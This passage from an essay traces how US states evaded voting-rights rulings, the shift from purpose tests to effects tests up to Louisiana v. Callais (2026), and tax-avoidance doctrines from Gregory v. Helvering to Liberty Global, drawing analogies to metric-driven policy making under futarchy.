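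Other states also reacted to *Smith*. Within weeks, South Carolina repealed its laws on primaries so that its Democrats could claim to be a purely private club, but lower federal courts rejected the claim in 1947. In 1946, Alabama began to require voters to "understand and explain" any article of the US Constitution, and a federal court struck down the requirement in 1949. Even so, the ruling in *Smith* did some good. Estimates of the share of Black adults in the South who were registered to vote rise from about 3% in 1940 to about 12% in 1947, although returning soldiers and registration campaigns also contributed.

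### Redrawing a city

Some evasions left the right to vote intact but changed which elections people could vote in. In 1957, as the number of Black voters in Tuskegee, Alabama, was growing, the state legislature replaced the city's square boundary with what the Supreme Court later called "a strangely irregular twenty-eight-sided figure". The new boundary placed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters, and no white voters, outside the city.

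In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the officials defended the new 28-sided boundary by citing the state's broad power over city boundaries. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this power did not protect a law whose "inevitable effect" was to discriminate. The Court also noted that the officials had never suggested a municipal purpose for the boundary, so the residents did not need a speech like Tillman's to make their case. Later courts had to decide what to do when a state does offer a purpose, and whether discriminatory results alone are enough to prove a violation.

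### Switching to devices that earlier decrees did not cover

From 1957 Congress tried to make voting lawsuits easier, and the Justice Department brought many, but they did little to raise Black registration. Between 1954 and 1964 the share of Mississippi's voting-age Black residents on the rolls rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. In Louisiana it rose from 31.7% to 31.8% in nine years. The white rate in both states was higher by about 50 percentage points or more. A single case could take 6,000 hours of work on old registration records. During four years of litigation in Dallas County, Alabama, federal courts twice found widespread discrimination, but the number of Black voters rose only from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age.

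When South Carolina challenged the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this record and explained why court rulings against voting discrimination had not ended it. Some states had "merely switched to discriminatory devices not covered by the federal decrees", while others had passed difficult new tests. Some local officials had ignored court orders or closed their registration offices so that nobody could register.

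The court's main example came from Forrest County, Mississippi. White applicants there had been getting help with their forms, and the registrar had overlooked their small mistakes. A federal appeals court ordered him to treat Black applicants the same way. The legislature responded by requiring every applicant in the state to complete the form without help or mistakes. It also added a test of good morals and let members of the public challenge applicants.

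On paper this treated everyone equally and was stricter than before, but most white adults had registered under the easy rules and did not need to apply again. Suppose a county has 10,000 white adults, of whom 7,000 are on the rolls, and 10,000 Black adults, of whom 600 are. Everyone else takes a new test, which half of each group passes. The rolls then contain 8,500 white voters and 5,300 Black voters, a gap of 3,200 even though the registrar has been fair. If only a tenth of each group passes, the rolls contain 7,300 white voters and 1,540 Black voters, a gap of 5,760. A legislature can therefore preserve more of the gap by making the test harder for everyone. Oklahoma's law of 1916 and Alabama's lifetime registration also worked by leaving the existing rolls alone.

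This was one reason the court upheld much stronger measures. The Act suspended literacy and similar tests in the areas it covered, even where officials might have applied them fairly from then on. It also stopped those areas from using new voting rules until federal officials or a court in Washington had cleared them. The court noted that some states had a history of adopting new rules to get around decrees against the old ones.

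### When the harm is the aim

The southern states are a poor guide to how often banning one harmful policy will lead to another. Tillman wanted fewer Black voters, so any substitute he would accept had to keep Black people from voting. Somebody searching for a policy that raises a metric may not want any harm. Someone who only wanted to raise employment, for example, could accept a harmless substitute for a duty to work, such as the wage subsidy.

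Black southerners voted overwhelmingly Republican after the Civil War, so a Democrat who cared only about winning seats had a reason to exclude them, whatever he thought of their race. In Louisiana, white registration also fell by more than 40% between 1897 and 1904, because poll taxes and literacy tests excluded poor white men too, and the grandfather clause that could exempt them was open for only a few months. Some of the politicians behind these laws were glad to lose those voters, but others had promised that no white man would lose the vote.

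Harm that is only a by-product may be harder to stop in court. Judges had Tillman's speeches as evidence of intent, and in Tuskegee they could ask what other purpose a 28-sided boundary served. If Alabama had been governed by a metric and the boundary had raised it, officials could have cited that increase as the purpose. The proposal to withdraw services from the mountain valley could be defended the same way, so it would probably pass a purpose test, which a measure fails only if its proponents intended the harm.

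The restrictions lasted so long partly because people who lost the vote could no longer help remove the legislators who had taken it from them. Under futarchy, a policy that made voting harder for the people it hurt would similarly make it harder for them to get the metric redefined, even if its proposer only wanted to save money on polling stations.

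## From a purpose test to an effects test, and the retreat since

The alternative to a purpose test is an effects test, under which a court can find a measure unlawful because of its results, regardless of intent. In the 1970s and 1980s, American judges and legislators adopted effects tests for employment and voting, largely because purpose had been hard to prove. The Supreme Court has since moved most of the way back to a purpose test in voting cases, and starting in 2025 the federal government stopped enforcing many of the other effects tests.

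### Diplomas at a power station

Until 1965, Duke Power's steam station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. That year the company dropped its racial restriction but began to require a high-school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of the labour department. On 2 July, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a federal ban on job discrimination, took effect, the company also began to require new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests.

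In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined the better departments before those departments required a diploma were still doing well there, so a diploma seemed to have little to do with the work.

The evidence of purpose was mixed, though the timing looks suspicious. The company had required diplomas in the better departments since 1955, when it still openly kept Black workers out of them, so it can't have invented the requirement to evade the ban. It also paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court let that finding stand but ruled for the Black employees anyway, without a dissent. It held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory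 in operation", unless they serve a real business need.

Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. Later cases, and a statute that Congress passed in 1991, settled the procedure:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

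Nobody has to prove a motive at any step.

For the first step, federal agencies since 1978 have generally treated a disparity as significant if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and the employer hires 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones. The ratio of the two rates is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the employer had hired 48 of the Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.8, which meets it.

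The four-fifths rule can mislead in both directions. If an employer hires three of five applicants from one group and two of five from the other, the ratio is also 0.67, but one more hire would close the gap. And if 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, although Black applicants failed five times as often.

### A results test for voting

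The effects test in *Griggs* depended on a statute, and in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court refused to read one into the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants, but the justices held that the guarantee of equal protection forbids only purposeful discrimination. They worried that a broader rule would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more, and therefore burden Black people more on average.

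Voting law soon went the same way. Mobile, Alabama, elected its three commissioners city-wide. Black residents made up 35% of the population and could vote freely, but they had never elected a candidate of their choice, because the white majority could outvote them for all three seats. With three districts, they might have won one. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court's controlling opinion held that the arrangement was unlawful only if officials had meant it to discriminate. Private plaintiffs filed only 10 suits of this kind in the year after the decision, compared with 60 in the year before, as Justice Elena Kagan notes in her dissent in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

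When the Mobile case went back for a new trial, the residents' historians found enough evidence about a 1911 law to persuade the judge that the legislators who passed it had meant to discriminate. To show this, the residents had to prove what those legislators were thinking some seventy years earlier.

By then Congress was already changing the law. In 1982 it amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to forbid any voting practice that results in denying or weakening people's right to vote because of their race. A practice breaks the law if, considering all the circumstances, members of a racial group have less opportunity than other voters to take part in politics and elect the representatives they want. Some senators feared that this would lead to racial quotas, so Congress also specified that the amendment gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its population.

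The Senate committee gave two main reasons for dropping the purpose test. Officials who discriminated could lay "a false trail" of resolutions with innocent explanations. The committee also said motive was the wrong question, because the issue was whether minorities had an equal chance to elect someone.

Kagan uses an imaginary state to show how the results test worked. One circular district is 90% Black, and the five districts around it are 90% white. Black residents vote mainly for Democrats and white residents mainly for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one slice in each of six new districts. If the districts and slices are equal in size, every new district is about 23% Black. Black voters, who used to choose one of the six representatives, no longer choose any.

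In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court set three conditions for a claim like theirs:

- The minority is large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
- Its members tend to vote for the same candidates.
- The white majority usually votes as a bloc to defeat those candidates.

The old circle satisfies the first condition, and the state's voting patterns satisfy the others. A court would then consider circumstances such as the state's history of discrimination, its lasting effects and the strength of the state's reasons for the map. With a long enough history of discrimination, the Black voters should win, even if nobody found out why the legislature cut up the circle.

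### One per cent and half a per cent

Courts also had to decide how large a difference in results had to be to matter. Arizona discarded the whole ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct. This affected slightly more than 1% of the Black, Hispanic and Native American voters who went to the polls on election day, and about 0.5% of other voters. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the majority stressed that the system worked for at least 98% of every group, while Kagan, dissenting, stressed that minority voters were about twice as likely to lose their votes. The ratio between the groups' rates of counted ballots is above 0.99, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

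The majority upheld the policy. It also declined to adopt the last step of a disparate-impact case, so a state need not show that a less harmful policy would fail to meet its aims. According to Kagan, no section 2 suit against a restriction on casting a ballot has succeeded since.

Claims about district maps held up for longer. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama argued that courts should compare its map with a large set of maps drawn by computer without information about race. If the typical map in the set had no more majority-Black districts than Alabama's, the state would win. One expert had generated two million such maps, and none had two majority-Black districts. The court rejected the comparison by five votes to four, partly because those simulations used old census figures and left out some of the usual criteria for drawing districts. It also repeated that section 2 concerns discriminatory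 effects, not intent.

### Louisiana v. Callais

Three years later the court changed course. Louisiana has six seats in the House of Representatives, and about a third of its people are Black. After the 2020 census, its legislature drew one majority-Black district and five majority-white ones. A federal judge found that this probably violated section 2, so the state drew a second majority-Black district. To protect three prominent Republicans, it ran the district about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport instead of using the maps the plaintiffs had suggested. A different group of voters then sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race.

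On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them by six votes to three. A state may sort voters by race only for a compelling reason, and the justices accepted that obeying section 2 could be one. But they held that section 2, properly read, had never required the second district. On the way to that conclusion they rewrote each part of the *Gingles* test:

| What plaintiffs must show | From 1986 | Since *Callais* |
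| --- | --- | --- |
| An alternative map | A reasonably drawn district could have a minority majority | The same, but on a map drawn without using race that meets all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones, just as well |
| Voting patterns | Minority and white voters support different candidates | The same, after controlling for party |
| Wider circumstances | Past and present discrimination and its lasting effects | Mainly intentional discrimination today |

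In Kagan's example, the legislature can now say that it cut up the circle to get six safe Republican seats. The plaintiffs' map must also contain six safe Republican seats. Since Black residents vote mainly for Democrats, no map with a majority-Black district can do that, so the claim fails at the first step.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, began with the words "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". A Republican in a mostly Democratic district also has little chance of electing a preferred candidate, and nobody thinks the law entitles that voter to a better district. In Alito's view, minority voters are likewise entitled only to the chance they get when a state applies its own lawful criteria. He described those criteria, such as compactness, protecting incumbents and helping a particular party win, as parameters in a mapmaker's algorithm.

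Alito also argued that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination, and that Congress may enforce that right but may not redefine it. He concluded that Section 2 can apply only where the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state discriminated on purpose. He denied that this standard requires a formal finding of intent, and said it spares judges the "fraught enterprise" of deciding what a legislature as an institution had in mind.

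Some of Alito's reasons concerned changes since 1986. Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections, both nationally and in Louisiana. Race had come to overlap with party, and in 2019 the court had ruled that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan maps. Plaintiffs therefore had a reason to present a partisan complaint as a racial one. Alito added that computers now let plaintiffs find a fairer map that meets all the state's aims, if one exists.

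Kagan replied that Congress had considered a purpose test in 1982 and rejected it. Earlier decisions had also let Congress ban practices with discriminatory results to prevent deliberate discrimination that nobody could prove. She did not think the old effects test would last for ever, because it stops applying once neighbourhoods mix or racial groups stop voting as blocs. Successful suits had become rarer in every decade since 1982.

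She doubted plaintiffs would do much better where race and party don't overlap. A state could say it wanted to protect a sitting member, keep an old district intact or make a seat more competitive, and the plaintiffs' map would have to serve that aim equally well.

Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) identifies a further problem with Alito's comparison. Every district has some white voters who can elect the candidate they want and some who cannot, and it is unclear why courts should compare Black voters with the second group. The criticism seems fair because, if the state's own criteria determine the baseline, the state can lower it by choosing different criteria.

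### New maps

Florida's House passed a new map by 83 votes to 28 within hours of the ruling, the Miami Herald reported. Louisiana had replaced its map by the end of May, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). Tennessee divided Memphis among three districts. This reduced the Black share of the population in the city's old district from 62% to just under 33%, according to NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up*. Republicans said the new districts were simply meant to help their party, which is the explanation that *Callais* protects.

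Alabama is a harder case for defenders of the ruling because three federal judges there had found that the legislature's 2023 map was an intentional effort to dilute Black votes. The judges rejected the claim that the map's aims were partisan. After *Callais* the Supreme Court told them to reconsider, and they reached the same conclusion. Just Security reports that the justices let Alabama use the map anyway on 2 June 2026, again by six votes to three.

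More changes are likely. The Legal Defense Fund, which litigates voting cases, reports in *Redistricting Watch* that Mississippi will redraw its map in 2027 and that civil rights groups have sued over the maps in Florida and Tennessee.

Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, quotes the law professor Travis Crum as saying that in the first election under the new maps, Republicans "failed to capitalize in four of the six states" where they had redrawn districts. Texas and North Carolina had redrawn theirs before the ruling. Crum attributes the Republican shortfall to very high Black turnout, and says nobody can know whether it will last. Wang (2026), in *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally*, reports that Democratic gains have for now held off a record fall in Black representation in Congress.

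In these states, the number of seats a party wins is rather like a metric. The law bars mapmakers from targeting voters by race, but because race and party overlap, they can achieve much the same result while pursuing seats. The 2026 results suggest that they can also do the harm without gaining the seats they sought.

### Retreat outside voting

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing all disparate-impact rules a low priority. He argued that such rules all but force employers to balance their workforces by race. The agency that handles job-discrimination complaints told its staff to close, by the end of September, those based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive its funds.

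These changes did not repeal the 1991 statute, so workers can still bring their own cases under it. But a worker turned down for a job rarely has the hiring records needed to show a disparity, which federal investigators could demand.

### What each test gets wrong

Some evidence supports Trump's argument. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and candidates who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city had discriminated against them because of race.

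An employer can also satisfy the four-fifths rule without improving its test. In the earlier example with 100 jobs, moving five from white to Black applicants results in 55 white hires and 45 Black hires, which raises the ratio to 0.82. The law forbids employers to do this, but the rule still gives them a reason to try. Justice Clarence Thomas has made a similar complaint about section 2 for more than thirty years, arguing that it led courts and legislatures to divide the country into racial districts. He would hold that it doesn't apply to district maps. The two million maps in the Alabama case give him some support, since they suggest a state would rarely draw a second majority-Black district without trying to.

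A purpose test avoids these problems but misses two kinds of harm. One is deliberate harm with a plausible excuse. A legislature can easily inflict it when the people it wants to exclude also differ from others in a way it may lawfully act on. In Louisiana, as few as 12% of white voters supported the candidates Black voters preferred, so almost any map that hurts Black voters has a partisan explanation. The other is unintended harm, as may have been the case at Duke Power.

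The procedure that grew out of *Griggs* limits the burden of an effects test, because an employer with a good reason for its practice can keep it. New Haven might have won a disparate-impact suit on that ground if it had kept the results. *Callais* gives plaintiffs no equivalent protection. Once a state names a lawful goal, they lose unless they can offer an alternative that fully achieves it, however severe the harm and however small the state's gain.

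### When nobody intended the harm

Futarchy would make purpose even harder to find. Suppose a mining company uses a program to write thousands of draft policies and submits the one most likely to pass, which happens to withdraw services from the mountain valley. The company wanted a profit, the traders wanted to forecast correctly, and the officials who adopted the policy had no choice.

Even proof that the company's managers knew about the harm might not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A court might find such a purpose if the managers had told the program to empty the valley, but it would have much more trouble if they had asked only for a policy that traders would approve.

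One way round the problem, suggested by Alito's opinion, is to compare the chosen policy with the others the search produced. If a state's algorithm yields many maps with majority-Black districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason, Alito would infer a racial motive. A court could likewise ask to see the mining company's other drafts. But under *Callais* an alternative must meet every lawful goal just as well, and raising the metric would be a lawful goal. If withdrawing services adds 0.020 to the welfare score, and a draft that pays willing families to move adds 0.019, that draft would not qualify as an alternative.

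An effects test would let the court consider the harm directly, but the procedure from employment law would need changes. Almost any policy affects some groups more than others. If officials checked a harmless proposal for effects on 20 groups, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm for each, they would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. In employment law, the employer's justification is supposed to filter out such cases. Under futarchy, every approved proposal already has a justification, because traders expect it to raise the metric. The outcome would therefore depend on whether a less harmful alternative could be found and how much of the metric the court would give up for it.

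## Tax avoidance and doctrines of substance over form

Taxpayers often admit that they arranged a transaction to pay less tax, so their purpose is rarely hard to prove. The harder question for a court is whether an arrangement that fits the words of the law should receive the tax benefit. Judges have worked on this problem for about a century, and several legislatures have written general rules for it.

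Tax planning is a search with a clear score, the tax saved minus the fees. Suppose a client would owe $2 million in tax on the sale of a business, and an adviser finds another legal form for the sale that cuts the tax to $300,000 and costs $200,000 in fees. Its score is $1.5 million. The adviser can compare many versions on paper before anyone signs. The versions may differ in almost nothing except legal form, since the client usually wants to end up in much the same economic position. Someone drafting public policies has less freedom, because most changes to a policy also change what happens to people.

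### Avoidance and evasion

Tax evasion, such as hiding income or filing a false return, is illegal. Tax avoidance means using the law's own terms to pay less tax, without lying about the facts. People often confuse the two, and Gleckman and Rosenthal, in *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders*, concede that "nobody can agree" on what such words mean. Despite its name, an evasive proposal is more like tax avoidance, since it can be made openly and violate none of the listed prohibitions.

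The best-known defence of avoidance comes from a British case involving the Duke of Westminster. The Duke could not deduct his household staff's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct certain annual payments promised by deed. He therefore signed deeds promising his staff such payments, on the understanding that they would keep working and not claim their full wages as well. In 1935 the House of Lords allowed the deductions by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin held that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their tax if they can, and that courts should not disregard the legal form of a payment in favour of its supposed substance.

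American judges accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. In the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", but he ruled against the taxpayer.

### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 United had an opportunity to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit. If it had sold them, it would have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed a surtax when United paid her the money as a dividend.

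The law let shareholders receive shares without immediate tax as part of a corporate "reorganization". The definition covered a transfer of assets to another company, provided that the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) gives the dates of Gregory's plan:

- On 18 September 1928, she had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware.
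- Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
- On 24 September, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory, who immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and declared a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner instead treated the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend. At the top rates of the time, 12.5% on long-term gains and a 20% surtax on dividends, she would have owed about $9,500 under her treatment and $26,700 under his. The actual difference depended on her other income. The plan was also meant to avoid the tax that United would have owed.

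A tax tribunal sided with Gregory because Averill was a real company and the transfers had happened. The tribunal also thought that a statute this detailed left little room for inference. Hand replied that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him. It accepted that a wish to save tax would not disqualify a genuine reorganisation, but asked whether Gregory had done "the thing which the statute intended". The law referred to a transfer made under a plan of reorganisation, which the justices took to mean a plan to reorganise a business. Averill did no business and existed for six days to pass shares from United to Gregory, so the court disregarded the reorganisation even though it met every term of the definition.

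Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, describes an objection by the tax scholar David Elkins to the result in Gregory's case. If United had owned only the Monitor shares, Gregory could have dissolved United itself and paid the lower capital gains tax, and nobody would have complained. She couldn't do so because United owned other assets that she didn't want to take out. Her plan therefore resembled both a permitted transaction and a taxed one, and a court can't decide which comparison to make by looking at substance alone.

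### Son of BOSS

Gregory's plan served one person, but by the late 1990s accounting firms, banks and law firms were designing schemes to sell to many clients. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry*, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines four that the accounting firm KPMG sold. Repeat sales make a longer search for a workable scheme worthwhile because they spread the design cost. If a scheme costs $1 million to design and 100 clients buy it, each client's share is $10,000.

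One mass-marketed shelter was known as Son of BOSS, after an earlier scheme called BOSS. Both exploited the rules on basis, which is roughly the amount that tax law treats someone as having invested in an asset. When the owner sells the asset for less than its basis, the difference is a loss, which can cancel out taxable gains. The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), a notice from the US tax agency, explains how the shelter created a basis that nobody had paid for. With round numbers, one version works like this:

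1. An investor buys an option for $10 million and sells a nearly identical one for $9.9 million, so the net cost is $100,000.
2. The investor transfers both positions to a partnership.
3. The investor claims a basis of $10 million in the partnership, counting the option bought but ignoring the obligation on the option sold.
4. The investor sells the partnership interest for its real value of about $100,000 and claims a loss of $9.9 million.

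The investor has lost nothing except fees. But if the investor also had a $9.9 million gain from selling a business, the artificial loss would cancel it. At a tax rate of 20%, that would save $1.98 million in tax.

The third step depended on the wording of the law. When a partnership takes over a partner's debt, the partner's basis normally falls by the same amount. Promoters argued that the obligation on the sold option was not a debt of this kind, because nobody yet knew whether the investor would have to pay anything. A 1975 Tax Court decision gave this argument some support.

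In another version, the investor borrowed $3 million under a loan with a stated principal of only $2 million and an unusually high interest rate. The partnership took over the loan, and the investor counted only $2 million of it as debt, which created a basis of $1 million with no real investment behind it. In a third version, described by the IRS (2003), the investor used the inflated basis to erase the gain on an asset and claimed no loss. The agency's lawyers had to drop two of their arguments because those applied only to losses.

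One would expect these variants from a search for the nearest unblocked strategy, but when the IRS condemned the original BOSS shelter in December 1999, promoters were already selling its successor. They had probably been exploring several gaps in the rules at once, without waiting for the agency to close the first.

In August 2000 the IRS announced that it would disallow the losses from Son of BOSS and from any "substantially similar" transaction. This wording let it pursue variants that it hadn't described, but it still had to find them. More than three years later, it learned of at least 500 undisclosed deals within 90 days (IRS, 2004). It then offered a settlement in which investors gave up all their claimed losses and, unless they had already disclosed the deal, paid a penalty of 10% or 20%. The IRS (2005) reported that it had identified just over 1,800 participants and collected $3.2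 billion from the 1,165 who were settling. The others faced a 40% penalty.

Disputes over shelters from this period are still in the courts. On 2 November 2026, Matheson (2026) rejected a couple's appeal over a $78.5 million shelter loss in *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. The tax years at issue began with 1999.

### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied British companies and their lawyers, used the term "creative compliance" for arranging a company's affairs to satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. One of their main examples was a British accounting law that required a company to include its subsidiaries' debts in the group's accounts. The law defined a subsidiary largely by who owned the shares or controlled the board, so companies kept large debts out of the accounts by setting up businesses that they controlled in practice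 but that fell just outside the definition.

McBarnet and Whelan blamed formalism, by which they meant a preference for precise rules that officials apply literally. Precise rules make a company's obligations clear, but they also show its advisers exactly how far they can go. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that the obvious remedy, a broader rule that refers to substance or purpose, would stay broad, because companies press for certainty, officials respond with guidance and lists of safe cases, and advisers can then work around the lists.

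### Three general tests

Anti-avoidance rules let a court look past the words that a scheme satisfies. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each have a general one:

| Rule | When the taxpayer loses the benefit | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, codified in 2010 | The transaction did not meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, or the taxpayer had no substantial non-tax purpose | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed |
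| United Kingdom, 2013 | Saving tax was a main purpose, and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action | 60% of the tax advantage, added in 2016 |
| Canada, amended in 2024 | Saving tax was one of the main purposes, and the transaction defeats the purpose of the provisions it uses | 25% of the tax benefit, unless disclosed |

Under the American version, the economic substance doctrine, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose, both apart from its tax effects. Son of BOSS would fail both requirements because the investor's real position hardly changes and nobody would pay fees for the two options without the tax loss.

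The penalty is strict, so a taxpayer can't escape it by showing that a lawyer approved the scheme. Its effect depends on the chance of being caught. If a scheme saves tax T, the authorities defeat it with probability p, and the penalty rate is r, the expected gain before fees and interest is

(1 − p)T − prT = T[1 − p(1 + r)].

With no penalty, the scheme's expected gain is positive unless defeat is certain. A 20% penalty makes it negative once the probability of defeat exceeds 83%, and a 40% penalty lowers that threshold to 71%. Even the higher rate won't deter someone who thinks the authorities will probably miss the scheme.

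The British test is often called "double reasonableness". A scheme that a judge finds unreasonable still passes if an informed person could reasonably disagree with the judge. The judge considers whether the results fit the principles behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority bears the burden of proof. Parliament made the test this strict so that the rule would catch egregious schemes without affecting ordinary tax planning.

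Canada made its anti-avoidance rule stricter in 2024. The rule previously exempted a transaction if the taxpayer undertook it primarily for reasons other than tax. It can now apply if saving tax was one of the main purposes. The court must still find that the transaction frustrates the provisions' purpose, but a significant lack of economic substance now counts towards that finding.

The Supreme Court of Canada had already applied the older rule broadly in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). Canadian law restricts the use of a company's past losses after someone acquires control of it. Deans Knight had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. An investor gained great influence over the company's future through an agreement, but never took a majority of the voting shares, which would have triggered the restriction. The court held by seven votes to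 one that the investor had obtained the functional equivalent of control, and denied the deductions.

### Liberty Global

The leading recent American case arose from a 2017 tax reform that taxed American companies each year on many of the profits of foreign companies they controlled. The reform also let them deduct some dividends from foreign companies. Congress intended the deduction for profits exempt from the annual tax. But the annual tax applied only to American shareholders who still held the foreign company on the last day of its tax year. If they sold it earlier, profits could escape the tax and still support the deduction.

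Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, designed a four-step plan around this gap, called Project Soy. It carried out the sixteenth and final version over four days in December 2018. As the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes it, the first three steps created $4.8 billion of paper profits in a Belgian subsidiary, mainly by rearranging debts within the group and changing the legal form of one of its companies. In the fourth, the company sold its interest in the subsidiary to its own British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The paper profits allowed it to treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it.

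The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but in 2022 a district judge held it invalid because the Treasury had not consulted the public first. The next year, the same judge denied the deduction anyway under the economic substance doctrine, a more general test.

On appeal, the government didn't dispute that Liberty Global's Project Soy complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global, which wanted a refund of nearly $110 million, admitted that the project's first three steps failed both parts of the economic substance test. It argued that the test didn't apply, because the statute requires it only where the doctrine is "relevant".

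On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses provisions mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. The company also argued that some of its steps, such as setting up a company, were basic business transactions that a congressional report had described as safe. The judges looked at the plan as a whole, reasoning that advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by adding a few basic transactions. McBarnet and Whelan had a very similar fear about lists of safe cases.

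Judge Allison Eid, dissenting, thought the majority had given the government "a blank check". She would apply the doctrine only where a tax provision uses a term that depends on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". She worried that applying it everywhere would undo Congress's choices, since Congress sometimes rewards transactions that make no sense without the tax benefit, such as trades in clean-energy credits. The majority accepted that Congress can grant such benefits, but found no sign that it had done so here.

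On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court had treated relevance as separate from the two-part test, so courts elsewhere may still disagree about when the doctrine applies. *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*, by the law firm Davis Polk, criticizes the April ruling for giving no meaningful guidance.

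Narrower anti-abuse rules also remain in use. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports that the Tax Court denied a trading firm more than $170 million in dividend deductions under one of these rules.

### Whether general rules reduce avoidance

Courts had disallowed losses without economic substance long before promoters sold the Son of BOSS tax shelter, yet more than 1,800 people took part. That is discouraging, but the economic substance doctrine did help the IRS recover much of the money, and advisers abandoned an unknown number of other schemes because of it.

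Statistical evidence has similar limits. It supports having strong anti-avoidance rules overall but gives little idea of how much a general rule adds. OECD economists found that stronger anti-avoidance rules were associated with less shifting of multinational companies' profits to low-tax countries. However, their measure combined general rules with specific ones, such as limits on interest deductions. Governments also tend to introduce a general rule along with other measures, which makes its separate effect hard to estimate.

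A general rule also does nothing if officials don't use it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Under industry pressure, IRS division blocked agents from using new law* (2024) reports that the division responsible for large businesses kept agents from applying the codified doctrine. The IRS defended its handling of the doctrine and said that people affected by its policies should have a chance to comment on them. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), a lawyer who represents taxpayers said the agency would probably use the doctrine more aggressively after Liberty Global's defeat.

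### The objection that people need clear law

Critics say that general rules tax people without telling them in advance what the law is. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* describes the agency's approach as "I know it when I see it". According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, a trade association that supported the company raised the objection on constitutional grounds, arguing that companies relying in good faith on the words of the code could face strict penalties without fair notice.

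The objection is weak in the case of Liberty Global itself. The company called its opportunity a "mismatch", knew that the Treasury might close it retroactively, and conceded that the first three steps served no substantial non-tax purpose. People who buy two options that nearly cancel out and then claim a $9.9 million loss also have a fair idea that they are avoiding tax.

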